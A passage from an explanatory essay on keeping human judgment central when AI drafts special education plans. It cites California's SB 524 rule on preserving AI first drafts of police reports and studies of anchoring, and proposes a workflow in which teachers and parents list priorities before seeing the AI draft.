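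Citations can help people check what is in a draft, but they don't direct people to what it leaves out. For example, a draft EHC plan might correctly cite a psychologist's report that recommends small groups. The caseworker might confirm the citation and move on without seeing that another report, which the draft does not cite, recommends one-to-one sessions.

### Keeping the first draft

Since January 2026, California has required the police to keep a record of AI drafting. According to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, it was the first state to make officers disclose their use of generative AI to draft reports. Under the law, SB 524 (Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*), each police report written with AI must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer must sign to confirm that they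 reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft, as the AI produced it, for as long as it keeps the report. It must also record who used the AI and which video or audio footage was used.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the law, values the first draft because it shows judges, defense lawyers and auditors which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. A similar rule for IEPs would let the Millers see whether the sessions down the hall came from the teacher or from the program. Storage would be almost the only cost. The rule would make people think harder only if knowing that others can compare the versions led them to review more carefully.

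Once a district has both versions, it may be tempted to count the changes and treat a heavily edited plan as a well-considered one. The study by Chanda and colleagues shows why that would be a mistake. It covered 736 decisions:

| Physician's answer | Right after seeing the AI | Wrong after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Physicians went from wrong to right in 110 decisions and from right to wrong in 23. A count of changes would not distinguish the improvements from the new mistakes, or a physician who weighed the AI's answer and rightly kept her own from one who barely read it. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who looked for assumptions changed their rating of the AI's work more often than the control group but were not significantly better at judging it.

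If districts rewarded edits, teachers would also have a reason to reword sentences that were fine. The AI's first draft can't show what a teacher would have written without it. For that, a school would need a dated note of what people thought before the draft existed, like the first answers participants gave in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs.

### Jackson's meeting, judgment first

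Two weeks before the meeting, before she opens a chatbot, Jackson's special education teacher uses her records to list the three things she thinks he most needs to work on, with a reason for each. His classroom teacher writes a list too. The school asks the Millers for their own list, and for anything they know about how Jackson learns that its staff might not. They can answer on paper or by phone. Nobody sees anyone else's list until all the lists are in, so the teacher's priorities can't anchor the parents'.

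The lists cover Jackson's needs but not where he will be taught. If the teacher wrote that he "will go to the resource room," her note could later serve as evidence of predetermination.

She then gives the drafting tool his assessments and progress records, but not the lists, because the tool might simply repeat them. The draft will be poorer without what the Millers know, but at this stage it is there for comparison. A week before the meeting, the parents receive all the lists and the draft, marked as a proposal. The main points might look like this:

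| Subject | Teachers | Parents | AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long words | First priority | Not listed | Goal of 80% accuracy |
| Finishing longer assignments | Second priority | Second priority | Not mentioned |
| Not standing out | Not listed | First priority | Sessions in a separate room |
| Listening to a recording while reading | Not listed | Works well at home | Not mentioned |
| Progress check every two weeks | Not listed | Not listed | Proposed |

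The team uses the differences as its agenda. It starts with the separate room, because that proposal conflicts with what matters most to the Millers. It compares the separate room with help in the ordinary classroom and writes down why it chose one over the other. Next it asks why the draft has no goal for longer assignments when both teachers and parents listed them. The recordings lead the team to discuss software that reads texts aloud, which nobody at the school had thought of. The program suggested the progress check, and the team accepts it after a minute because it is a good idea.

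Decoding also stays on the agenda, even though the teachers' views match the draft. Both are based on the same test scores, so the match is weaker support than it looks. Mrs. Miller asks why the target is 80%, and the teacher checks how well Jackson reads now before anyone settles on a number.

No trial appears to have tested this sequence at an IEP meeting. The doctors in Everett's trial worked alone, as did the people who chose ingredients or reviewed writing plans. The evidence for the sequence comes from results for separate parts of the process, and some of those results are mixed.

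This workflow would probably help most with anchoring and omissions, because people write their lists before they see the draft. It would help less with factual errors, because someone would still have to check the draft's test scores and session times against the reports. A school that has already decided on the separate room could collect every list, hold the discussion and still refuse to change its decision, though the lists would make that easier to prove.

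People may also cling to what they have written. In Chanda's study, physicians who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's correct one in 36% of cases. A teacher who has written that decoding is the first priority, and shown this to the parents, may find that priority harder to give up than a goal that a chatbot proposed.

Each person might take 15 minutes to write a list, and comparing the lists with the draft might take another half hour. The teacher would need 45 minutes in total, more than a third of a two-hour saving like the one North Somerset reports for EHC plans. The meeting could also run longer, although the team can move quickly through undisputed points.

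The sequence is harder for the Millers than responding to a draft, because commenting on a plan is easier than filling an empty page. Some parents will send nothing back. The teacher would then have to call them and ask for their input before she opens the chatbot.
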